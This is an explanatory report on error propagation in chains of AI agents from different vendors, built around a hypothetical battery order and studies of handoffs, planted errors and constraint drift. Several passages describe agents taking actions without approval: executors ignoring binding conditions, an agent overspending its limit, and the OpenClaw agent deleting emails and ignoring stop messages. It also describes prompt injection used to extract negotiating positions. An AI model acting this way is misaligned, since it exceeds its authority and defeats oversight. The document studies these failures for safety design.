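# Error propagation when AI agents from different vendors hand off work to each other

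## Chains of agents from different developers and what a handoff transfers

Error propagation between AI agents occurs when a mistake in one agent's output changes the output of the agents that work after it. The problem arises wherever one agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another, which may pass it on again. The receiving agent usually sees only what the sending agent put in its message. If that message contains a wrong number or leaves out a condition, the receiver often has nothing to check it against and builds on the mistake.

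Companies have begun to connect agents from different developers, and research on what goes wrong when they do is new. Many of the experiments use only one developer's models or simulate the handoff. Other evidence comes from older fields, such as hospital medicine, where people have long handed unfinished work to one another.

### The companies behind one agent

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software turns that text into actions, such as a database search or an email, and feeds the results back so that the model can plan the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow by this loop of planning, acting and observing.

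The vendor is the company that builds and supplies the agent. The deployer is the organisation that runs it, and the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The deployer and principal are often the same, as when a retailer runs an agent to buy its own stock. When a travel agency runs an agent for its customers, the agency is the deployer and the customers are the principals.

An agent's vendor need not own the model it runs on, so one agent can involve three companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, describes the Breeze agents from HubSpot, a business software company. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot is the vendor and supplies the platform. The deployer is the business that buys Breeze, fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot cannot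 foresee every use of the agents, and its customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

A chain begins only when one agent passes work to another, so a single agent with three companies behind it is not a chain. Reid and colleagues count a vendor and its customer as jointly deploying a single agent. Agents from different vendors may also run on the same model, which may affect whether the receiving agent notices the sender's mistakes. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine let the customer choose among model providers.

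### Task, information, authority and responsibility

A handoff is the passing of a task from one agent to another, with some of the information, authority and responsibility that go with it. Researchers who have tried to formalise delegation list similar elements. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) models delegation as a graph of users, agents and tools in which each link carries goals, context, authority and accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from dividing a job into pieces, because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority, and with them accountability for the outcome.

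Information covers whatever the sender passes on about the task, such as figures, deadlines, history and conditions. When the receiver belongs to another company, the sender has good reasons to withhold some of it. A buyer's agent should not reveal the highest price it would accept, and a customer's consent may not extend to the other company. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks that need a lot of context expose more private material, and that tasks needing little are easier to give to a less trusted party. The facts that would help the receiver most can therefore be the ones the sender has most reason to withhold.

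Authority is permission to act, such as to spend money, sign an order or open a file. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means transferring contractual duties from one party to another, and turns it into limits that software can check before an agent acts. A permission may apply only under a stated condition or until a set time, end after a fixed number of links in the chain, or require approval from several principals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds that authority must stay contained along every link, so an agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Agents don't reliably respect such limits on their own. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that receiving agents tend to assume a request from upstream already has approval.

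Responsibility is the duty to get the task right and to answer for it if it goes wrong. A handoff transfers responsibility less completely than it transfers a file, because the sender may still owe the result to its own principal after the receiver accepts the work.

A handoff can transfer some of these without the others. For example, a sender can grant full authority but supply only some of the facts, or hand over every document but keep the right to approve the result.

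A tool call transfers less than a handoff does. An agent that gets today's exchange rate from a currency converter continues with its own plan, and the converter takes over no part of the job. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish the two by complexity, presuming that a delegated task exceeds what an ordinary software subroutine would handle. The industry has separate protocols for the two cases. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and that six, all of them enterprise platforms, supported Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol by which one agent delegates a task to another. The distinction is less clear when a company puts an agent behind a tool's interface. The calling agent then treats the exchange as a tool call, although another agent has interpreted the request, made a plan and acted on it.

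In a debate between agents, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise or vote. Designers use debates on the theory that an answer several agents agree on is more likely to be right. Every agent in a debate has the original question throughout, whereas an agent receiving a handoff may never see it. An experiment on debates can therefore show how readily one agent defers to another, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a handoff message leaves out a condition.

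### When the receiver belongs to someone else

Connecting agents creates problems even when one organisation controls all of them. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) considered a company whose personnel agent must coordinate with the agents that provide computer access and set up payroll. They argued that a collection of individually safe agents can still be unsafe. In August 2026 the same group, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, extended the analysis to agents that work across organisations. Their report sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

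Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can set the rules for the whole system. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept a common framework, negotiated among themselves or supplied by a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each organisation still governs its own agents, while the framework governs what passes between them. In *open environments*, there is no common framework and an agent meets counterparties that nobody vouches for, so it is safest to start by assuming that any of them may be hostile.

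The tiers depend on who governs the agents, not who built them. A company that buys agents from four vendors and runs them all itself still has singular governance, because it can change their instructions, restrict their permissions or switch them off. Two firms that deploy the same vendor's agent against each other in a negotiation are outside that tier, although no work crosses a vendor boundary. Organisations can also misjudge which tier they are in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers acquires an agent its owner does not govern as soon as a customer sends an AI browser instead.

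When the receiving agent belongs to another organisation, the sender cannot see its instructions, configuration or current state. The model it runs on is also hidden unless a contract requires disclosure. The two sides may use the same word for different things without either noticing. Each organisation keeps its logs, identity records and monitoring to itself, and by default nobody can combine them into one account of what happened.

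Testing is also harder across companies. Within one company, engineers can run the whole chain in a test environment before it handles real orders, but agents from different companies may first interact in live use. Reid and colleagues propose joint tests in a shared environment. Without those, a company can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to encounter, perhaps from copies of its own, but the test's usefulness depends on how accurately the company guesses how the other agents work.

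The most consequential change is that one party can no longer undo its agent's actions. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, executing a trade or deleting a database. A commitment to another company is also irreversible, even if it is only a message, because the other company acts on it. A supplier, for example, sets stock aside, ships goods and commits its own subcontractors.

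Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. The buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its own system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. A manager could have reversed the overspend if it had stayed within the company, but here the practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed, much slower than the agents make commitments.

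How often any of this happens is unknown. Reid and colleagues based the tiers on reasoning about the literature and conversations with industry, and they note that data on real agent failures remain scarce, partly because companies want to protect their reputations.

### How far such chains exist

Most deployed agents still work for people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 67 systems whose main users could be classified, 92.5 per cent served humans, mostly employees of the deploying company. The rest served other software, including ordinary internal services as well as agents. Among the deployed systems, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues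 advise against reading the figures as fixed rates.

Reid and colleagues found a similar picture when they consulted industry in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except for coding agents that start helpers for parts of a job. Some customer-facing systems did use handoffs, typically from an agent that sorts queries to an agent that specialises in them. These systems passed on the full original context, often with only one agent active at a time, which leaves little room for the failures that are a concern in longer chains.

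The use of AI agents in trade between companies has gone furthest in procurement, but some of the reported negotiations have an agent on only one side. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding. At Walmart, however, agents from the vendor Pactum negotiate with human suppliers, according to Reid and colleagues. People also represent most of the carriers that negotiate freight rates with the agents of HappyRobot, whose customers include DHL and Ryder. PYMNTS also described more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, but those took place in a research competition led from MIT. One strong entrant used prompt injection, text written so that a model treats it as an instruction, to make opposing agents disclose their private bargaining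 positions.

There are signs that consumers are starting to use agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase and lets the merchant recognise that an agent is paying. Agents are harder to recognise elsewhere. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of their 30 agents disclose AI involvement by default, and six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary browser would. A company that believes all its customers are human may therefore have no way to tell whether they are.

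On this evidence, agents from two organisations do encounter each other, but chains of several agents under several owners, with no person in between, were not yet documented as routine in mid-2026, though they seemed close.

### An invented order for 400 battery packs

In a hypothetical chain of agents, a manufacturer tells its purchasing agent, A, to order 400 battery packs for delivery by 12 March. The packs must not ship until a transport safety certificate is on file. This is a binding condition, one that forbids an action until a requirement is met.

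A passes the order to B, a sourcing agent that a procurement firm runs on the manufacturer's behalf. B receives the task of finding a supplier, the details of the order, authority to commit the manufacturer's money, and responsibility for choosing a supplier that can meet the terms. B places the order with C, the supplier's sales agent. C accepts it and books transport with D, a freight company's agent. D's task is only to move some pallets from one address to another, and D receives information about the certificate only if C includes it.

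Each of the four agents has a different vendor and a different deployer. If all four companies trade on one platform whose terms bind them, the chain falls under federated governance. If B found the supplier through a web search and no common rules apply, B and the supplier are dealing in an open environment. In both cases, A never exchanges a message with D, and once a lorry has collected the packs, the manufacturer cannot call it back by correcting an entry in its own system.

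Three faults can enter this chain. B writes 4,000 where A wrote 400. Somewhere on the way to D, the certificate condition becomes "certificate to follow". C reads 12 March as the day the packs leave the warehouse, but the manufacturer needs them to arrive by then.

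## How errors grow or shrink along a chain

Suppose each of the four agents handling the battery order does its own part correctly 95 per cent of the time. People often estimate the whole chain's reliability by multiplying the four rates. This gives 0.95^4, so the order would come out right about 81 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, ten such agents would get it right about 60 per cent of the time, and twenty about 36 per cent.

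The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on four assumptions: the task needs every step, the agents' errors are independent, no agent corrects another's work, and an answer is simply right or wrong. Real chains sometimes violate each of these, and the true success rate can then be higher or lower than 81 per cent, depending on which assumption fails.

### The premises behind the multiplication

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states similar premises formally, for agents that work side by side and send their results to one combiner. If each of n agents makes an error with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the combined result, that result fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than n times p. With four agents that each have a 5 per cent error rate, the result fails 3.7 times as often as with one agent, just under the limit of four. The theorem also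 covers a combiner that catches a share d of the errors, so that each agent contributes a surviving error with probability p(1 − d). If the combiner catches half, the failure rate for four agents drops from 18.5 to 9.6 per cent.

The battery order does need every step to be correct, because a wrong supplier, quantity or delivery address ruins it. Other work can tolerate some errors. For example, when three agents research the same supplier and a fourth takes the majority view, one wrong report does no harm.

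Independence is harder to judge, because correlated errors (errors that different models make on the same inputs more often than chance would predict) have two opposite effects. If all four agents fail on the same difficult 5 per cent of orders, the chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time, well above 81. But agents with the same weaknesses are also less likely to catch one another's mistakes. A wrong input can also cause new mistakes. An agent told that an order for 400 packs is for 4,000 may sensibly choose a larger supplier and a slower form of transport, both wrong for the real order.

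A single success rate counts an order for 410 packs and an order for 4,000 equally as errors, though only one of them is a disaster.

### What correction does to the total

The premise that nobody corrects anything matters most to the result. Let e(k) be the probability that the work is wrong after k agents, starting from e(0) = 0. Each receiver corrects a share c of the errors that reach it, and it spoils correct work at a rate r. Then

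e(k+1) = e(k)(1 − c) + (1 − e(k))r.

The first term is the incoming error that the receiver does not remove, and the second is the error that the receiver adds. With r = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the probability of error is 5 per cent after one agent, 7.3 after two, 8.3 after three and 8.7 after four, which is less than half of the 18.5 per cent that multiplication gives. However long the chain becomes, the probability levels off at r/(c + r), here about 9.1 per cent, because each agent then removes as much error as it adds. Setting c to zero gives the same result as multiplication.

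The mistyped quantity shows that c depends on what the receiving agent can compare a message with. B's message to C asks for 4,000 packs, and nothing in it contradicts that number. A supplier welcomes a large order, so for this error c may be close to zero. It would be higher if B had also passed on the manufacturer's spending limit, because the price of 4,000 packs would exceed a limit set for 400. D has even less to check against, since it receives only a number of pallets and two addresses. By then C has set the stock aside, so a correction by D would fix the freight booking but leave the manufacturer in a dispute with its supplier. If C and D each caught half of such errors, the wrong quantity would get past both of them a quarter of the time, but if neither has anything to compare it with, it always gets past them, however capable they are.

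An average value of c can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of all new errors are of a kind the next agent always catches, such as an impossible postcode, and the other half are of a kind no later agent ever catches, such as a plausible but wrong quantity. The next agent still catches half of new errors on average, but the total keeps climbing because the second kind accumulates exactly as in the multiplication argument.

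| Errors that each receiver corrects | After 4 agents | After 10 agents | After 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| One in ten | 15.9% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Half, whatever the error | 8.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| All errors of one kind, none of another equally common kind | 11.8% | 24.3% | 41.2% |

These rates are illustrative. No experiment has yet measured c and r for handoffs between agents from different vendors, but several have measured something close to one or the other.

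### Chains in which false claims became rarer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) built chains from OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3-70B. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into single factual claims, compared these with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. This gave a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more false or unsupported content.

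In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents.

Agents can reduce errors by deleting claims, but they can lose correct information in the same way. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and classed 35.2 per cent as corrected and another 19.4 per cent as weakened, meaning closer to what the evidence supported. Errors survived unchanged in 21.3 per cent of cases and got worse in 7.3 per cent. Agents dropped 11.4 per cent of the claims, and in 3.8 per cent they distorted or needlessly removed a claim that had been true. Cutting a doubtful sentence improves the hallucination score even if the sentence was correct. A message that omits the battery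 order's safety certificate contains no false claim about the certificate, so this kind of score would not reflect the loss of a binding condition.

The corrected share, 0.35, is this experiment's closest estimate of c. Using it instead of 0.5 would raise the error in the four-agent example from 8.7 to 10.9 per cent. This is a rough guide at best, because the experiment's percentages cover true claims as well as false ones.

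Correction may also not explain the whole fall in the score, because some of it could reflect how Llama writes. In the main results, Llama's average score equals the average for third place in the chain to six decimal places, and GPT's equals the average for first place, as would happen if GPT always went first and Llama always went last. A separate test covered all six possible orders. Chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT at 0.326 and 0.338. When GPT wrote first, with no earlier answer to work from, it averaged 0.418. GPT therefore did better when it had two other models' answers to work from, which suggests real correction, but the choice of the last model accounts for a good part of the drop.

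Models from different developers passed work to each other in these chains, which is rare in this research. However, a single team ran all of the agents, and every agent kept the original question, so no receiver had to rely on the sender's account of the task.

### One planted error that spread to almost every agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error instead of averaging over many. They built a team of three or four agents in each of six open-source frameworks, which are software kits for building such teams. They edited the standing instructions of the agent that first received work, adding a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted how many agents used the notice in their output, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

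In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents had. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread. How fast the error spread depended on the team's layout. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. In a star, where a central agent coordinates the others, it spread to the workers as soon as the central agent had adopted it. Where all agents read one shared conversation, it reached them all within three steps.

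The mathematical model in *From Spark to Fire* has the same form as the correction formula:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))f_i(t).

Here s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t. The rate δ at which agents drop the error replaces c, and the probability f that an agent picks it up replaces r. Unlike the constant r, f rises with the number of neighbours that already hold the error. If each of m such neighbours passes it on with probability β, then f = 1 − (1 − β)^m. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for a team in which everyone reads everyone else. At that value, an agent has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the error in a round if one neighbour holds it, and an 84 per cent chance if four do. A claim repeated by several agents can look confirmed even when they all got it from the same source.

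The estimates of δ were tiny, between 0 and 0.025, partly because of the test used to fit the model. Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless code word in teams of five agents and checked whether it appeared in later outputs. The code word contradicted nothing, so no agent had reason to reject it.

They also derive a criterion for early growth: an error will tend to spread if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the communication network, reflects how strongly messages feed back through the team. In a one-way chain, messages never return to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet the one-way chain had the highest β of all the layouts, 0.92, and in the fitted model the code word reached 92 per cent of its agents. The criterion misses this spread because it describes errors that circulate and reinforce themselves, and an error in a handoff only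 has to be passed on.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the coordinating agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 15.9 per cent of the team in one framework and 9.7 per cent in the other. In the battery order, B most resembles a coordinator, because C and D learn what the manufacturer wants only through B.

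Xie and colleagues also found that a late correction leaves more work to redo. When they intervened at step 2, the team had accumulated 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and by step 6 it had accumulated 3.9. They argue that errors become harder to reverse with time because later work builds on them, but their measurement does not show that agents resist late correction. They tested each framework separately and do not name the models behind the agents, so it is unclear whether any work passed between agents from different vendors.

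False claims became rarer in *Hallucination Cascade*, but in *From Spark to Fire* the team came to accept one. The correction formula can fit both results, with a moderate c for the first and a c near zero for the second. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* answered questions about well-known subjects and could check earlier answers against the original question and their training. The agents in *From Spark to Fire* had no knowledge of where the data source was, and the notice appeared among instructions that the entry agent was supposed to follow. Orders between companies consist largely of private facts like quantities, dates and approvals. An agent cannot use its training to check how many battery packs a manufacturer wants, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to such facts.

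### Architecture, and a figure that is easy to misread

A team's architecture determines which agents exchange messages and whether any of them checks the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared five architectures. One was a single agent. In the independent design, several agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated with one another, and the hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of architecture, benchmark and model, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same computing budget.

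Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. They estimated both figures from the volume of text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figures cannot compare failure rates, because the single agent already failed 53.4 per cent of its tasks and nothing can fail 17 times as often as that. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites them alongside its theorem about failure probabilities, but reading them as ratios of failure rates would wrongly suggest that an orchestrator catches about three-quarters of all errors.

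For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio between teams and single agents at about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates were similar for single agents (46.6 per cent), centralised teams (46.3), decentralised teams (47.7) and hybrids (45.2), but lower for independent agents (37.0). The amplification factor had no significant effect on performance in their statistical model, either alone or in combination with the number of tools. That test was weak because the factor took one fixed value per architecture, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effects of other differences between architectures.

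Another of their measures, the rate of factual errors, gives better evidence that checking helps. Architectures in which agents checked one another's work had 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4 per cent fewer on financial analysis, where the outputs are structured numbers. Independent agents had 4.6 per cent more. The gain depended on the kind of error. Failures to use information established earlier fell from 15.8–25.2 per cent of cases at baseline to 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator. Numerical errors that built up through rounding or unit conversion fell less, from 20.9–24.1 per cent to 18.3 per cent, and the hybrid design raised them to 26.4 per cent. More communication did not bring more correction. Hybrid teams used about six times as many turns as a single agent and introduced misunderstandings in 12.4 per cent of cases.

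Dividing a task among agents can also lower the success rate when no agent passes on an error. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and a centralised team 28.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents using their fixed budget on messages about jobs that needed only a few actions. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, against 34.9 per cent for a single agent.

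None of the five designs is a chain of handoffs, and in the main experiments each team used models from one developer. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark, and some of these teams combined models from different developers. The centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model, and the decentralised ones scored 2.0 points above. These comparisons vary the strength of the models as well as their developer, so they are weak evidence of what happens when work passes between vendors.

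### Counting failures by type

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined trajectories, the full records of what agents wrote and did on a task, and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: flaws in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Agreement on the labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Xie and colleagues describe the work as an analysis of more than 1,600 trajectories in which weak delegation and ambiguous instructions recur as root causes.

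MAST is useful as a vocabulary, but its counts of how often each failure occurs are a poor guide to current agents because they come from models since superseded. Its three groups also don't measure propagation. If C accepts the order for 4,000 packs without question, an analyst might file this under verification. That label doesn't show whether D could have caught the mistake, or how much of the harm was already done when the order reached C. Finding that out requires comparing what happened with how the same order would have gone without the mistake.

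### Predicting spread from one agent at a time

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Its model, REPA, uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly a whole workflow will react to an error.

The measurements come from paired runs. The researchers run a workflow on a question, then run it again with the same settings and one injected error, such as a changed date. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The original run does not have to be correct, because REPA measures only what the injected error changed.

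Yu and colleagues use many such pairs to fit two maps for every agent. The first describes how the injected error and the outputs of earlier agents combine to change the agent's input, and the second describes how a change in the input changes the output. Both maps are matrices, tables of non-negative weights, so a factual error in the input can appear partly as a hallucination in the output. Fitting the maps separately makes it possible to tell whether an agent received a badly distorted message or reacted badly to a small distortion.

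To predict the effect of a new error, REPA takes the measured change at the point where the error enters and applies the maps in the order in which the agents run. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, without checking what the agents actually wrote. In a simple chain with a single category of error, this amounts to multiplying the weights. If B passes on 0.8 of a distortion and C passes on half of what it receives, 0.4 of the original distortion reaches D. Where an error can travel by several routes, REPA adds the contributions. The weights correspond to 1 − c in the correction formula, but REPA has no equivalent of r, so it predicts no change if nobody injects an error. Its scores are therefore responses to injected errors, not probabilities of failure.

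Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on six kinds of workflow, including a sequential chain, a debate and a hierarchy, with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the test conditions by predicted response and by measured response. Across three models, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. Direct regression, which fits one map from the injected error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. Knowing how the agents react and how they are connected evidently helps identify the fragile workflows.

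REPA helps much less with predicting the size of the effect than with ranking. Its average error in the predicted scores was 0.23, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. The same gap between ranking and size appears in ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas that the team built for such paired tests. Rank correlations there ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. On questions about DNA, the predicted sizes were also accurate, with an average error of 0.02, but on photosynthesis the error was 0.39 even though the ranking was good.

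In the experiments, the damage also depended on how many agents received the error. When every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents with a clean copy of the input could evidently make up for the misled one. A strict chain of handoffs lacks this protection, because every agent after the mistake works from the wrong version. The effect also varied by workflow. With one model, false information given to all agents cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent in a densely connected team, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in one that worked through rounds of feedback.

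Yu and colleagues then used the fitted maps to decide where to add evidence. Giving retrieved documents to only the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and increased the text processed by 16 per cent. Giving the documents to every agent required nearly twice as much text as giving them to the selected agent, and did clearly better with one of the three models, slightly better with another and worse with the third.

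The correlation of 0.84 needs some caution because the scoring behind it was not fully blind. The observer also received a description of the injected error, though it was told not to treat this as evidence. A later check found that the chosen observer agreed well with two stronger models about factual errors and moderately about hallucinations, but Yu and colleagues state that this does not validate the earlier scores.

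All three models tested were from Alibaba's Qwen family, so no workflow combined models from different developers. REPA would also be harder to use across companies, because fitting its maps took about 100 paired measurements per agent and required access to what each agent received and wrote in both runs. A manufacturer could collect these measurements for its own purchasing agent, but it would need the supplier's cooperation to collect them for the supplier's agent.

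## Context that is lost and context that misleads

A message can fail to pass on the certificate condition in the battery order in two ways. It may leave the certificate out, so the next agent doesn't know to ask about it. Or it may mention the certificate in words that no longer forbid shipping, such as "certificate to follow", so the next agent knows about the requirement but ships without waiting for the certificate.

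*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the general problem constraint drift, meaning that a safety constraint loses practical force as work passes through a multi-agent system. This can happen even when every agent can still read the constraint. Experiments with coding agents show that one apparent remedy, giving the receiver everything the sender had, can mislead the receiver as well as inform it.

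### How a requirement turns into a remark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in a simulated three-stage office workflow in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewer sees the full record and finds an unmet requirement, such as missing approval to send a document outside the company. The model then writes a handoff. Finally, an executor picks an action from a fixed list. The executor sees the handoff and the goal, but not the company's policy or whether anyone has given approval. The reviewer found the problem in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any failure arose later.

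The study describes a binding condition with four fields. The stop status forbids an action for now; for the battery packs, it is "do not ship". The prerequisite is what must happen before the ban ends, in this case having a transport safety certificate on file. The owner is the person or department that can settle the matter, perhaps the supplier's compliance office. The fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime, which might be to keep the packs in the warehouse and tell the manufacturer.

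Sun and colleagues had models write handoffs under various pressures and compared these with handoffs that copied the condition directly. They counted a condition as weakened if the handoff dropped an important field or presented the requirement as a caveat or something to check later.

| How the model wrote the handoff | Condition weakened | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the condition directly | 0% | 0% |
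| Left approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the record repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it repeatedly but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated compression damaged almost every handoff, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving approval to a later agent, plausibly because a thin summary gives the executor little encouragement to proceed, while a promise of a later check sounds like permission. In one example of deferred approval, a note in memory looked like authorisation, and the executor inherited the duty to obtain the real approval, with no responsible person named.

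Telling executors that an approval was missing did little to stop them. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues restored one field at a time to damaged handoffs. Executors chose the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of runs without any repair, and in 73.4 per cent when the prerequisite was restored, even though every handoff then identified the missing approval. When only the stop status was restored, they never chose the forbidden action. However, nearly half of the handoffs repaired this way still did not identify the approval that would end the ban, so an agent might know that it must wait but not what for.

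These percentages show how handoffs can fail under pressure, not how often real ones do. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose the pressures. The "repeated" compressions were simulated stages within a single model response. The executor was also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat block an action, which makes forbidden actions more likely once a requirement has become a caveat. Results varied widely across the six model configurations, which came from MiniMax, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Across all conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini never chose the forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on chose it in 58.3 per cent of runs. Each run used one configuration throughout, so the study did not test handoffs between different vendors' models.

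### A safe result from a damaged record

An agent can still act safely on a bad handoff if something else blocks the unsafe action. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to executors in two set-ups. The executors chose the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs and recognised the binding condition in 6.2 per cent. When all four fields were restored, they recognised the condition in 99.2 per cent of runs and never chose the forbidden action.

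The researchers then left the handoffs unrepaired and told the executors to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 per cent, and stricter versions of the check brought them to zero. But 95.3 per cent of the handoffs were still damaged, because the check changed only how the executors used the handoffs.

Judging the workflow only by its last action would make the two remedies look almost equal. It would also miss damage in the main experiment. Under repeated compression, 97.2 per cent of handoffs had a weakened condition and 31.9 per cent of runs ended in a forbidden action, so at least 65 per cent of runs had a damaged record but an acceptable result.

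In the battery order, A's instruction to B contains all four parts of the certificate condition. B writes to C: "400 packs, delivery by 12 March, certificate to follow." This message mentions the certificate but omits the ban on shipping, the name of whoever must supply the certificate, and the instruction to hold the packs. C takes "certificate to follow" to mean that the paperwork will arrive after the goods, and books a lorry. C's message to D lists only some pallets and two addresses, so the condition that B weakened is now missing altogether.

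Suppose the freight company requires its agent to see transport papers before collecting batteries. D asks for the certificate, C has none, and the packs stay in the warehouse. The manufacturer gets the result it wanted and has no reason to inspect the messages. But D's refusal doesn't correct C's file on the order, which still says "certificate to follow". If C rebooks with a carrier that has no such rule, or copies the terms into the manufacturer's next order, the packs can leave without a certificate.

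### What summaries drop

Much of the evidence on missing conditions comes from compaction, a related operation inside a single agent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When an agent's history nears that limit, its software usually has a model summarize the history and continues from the summary instead. The agent then depends on the summary much as a receiver depends on a sender's message.

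Willison (2026) quoted an account by Summer Yue, who had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails and kept going while she sent messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary kept the instruction to wait for approval in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the instruction in two of those sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had left it out. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number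 of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Some of the remaining deletions may have come from misleading content in the summaries, since at least one described the task as deleting emails when the user had asked only for suggestions.

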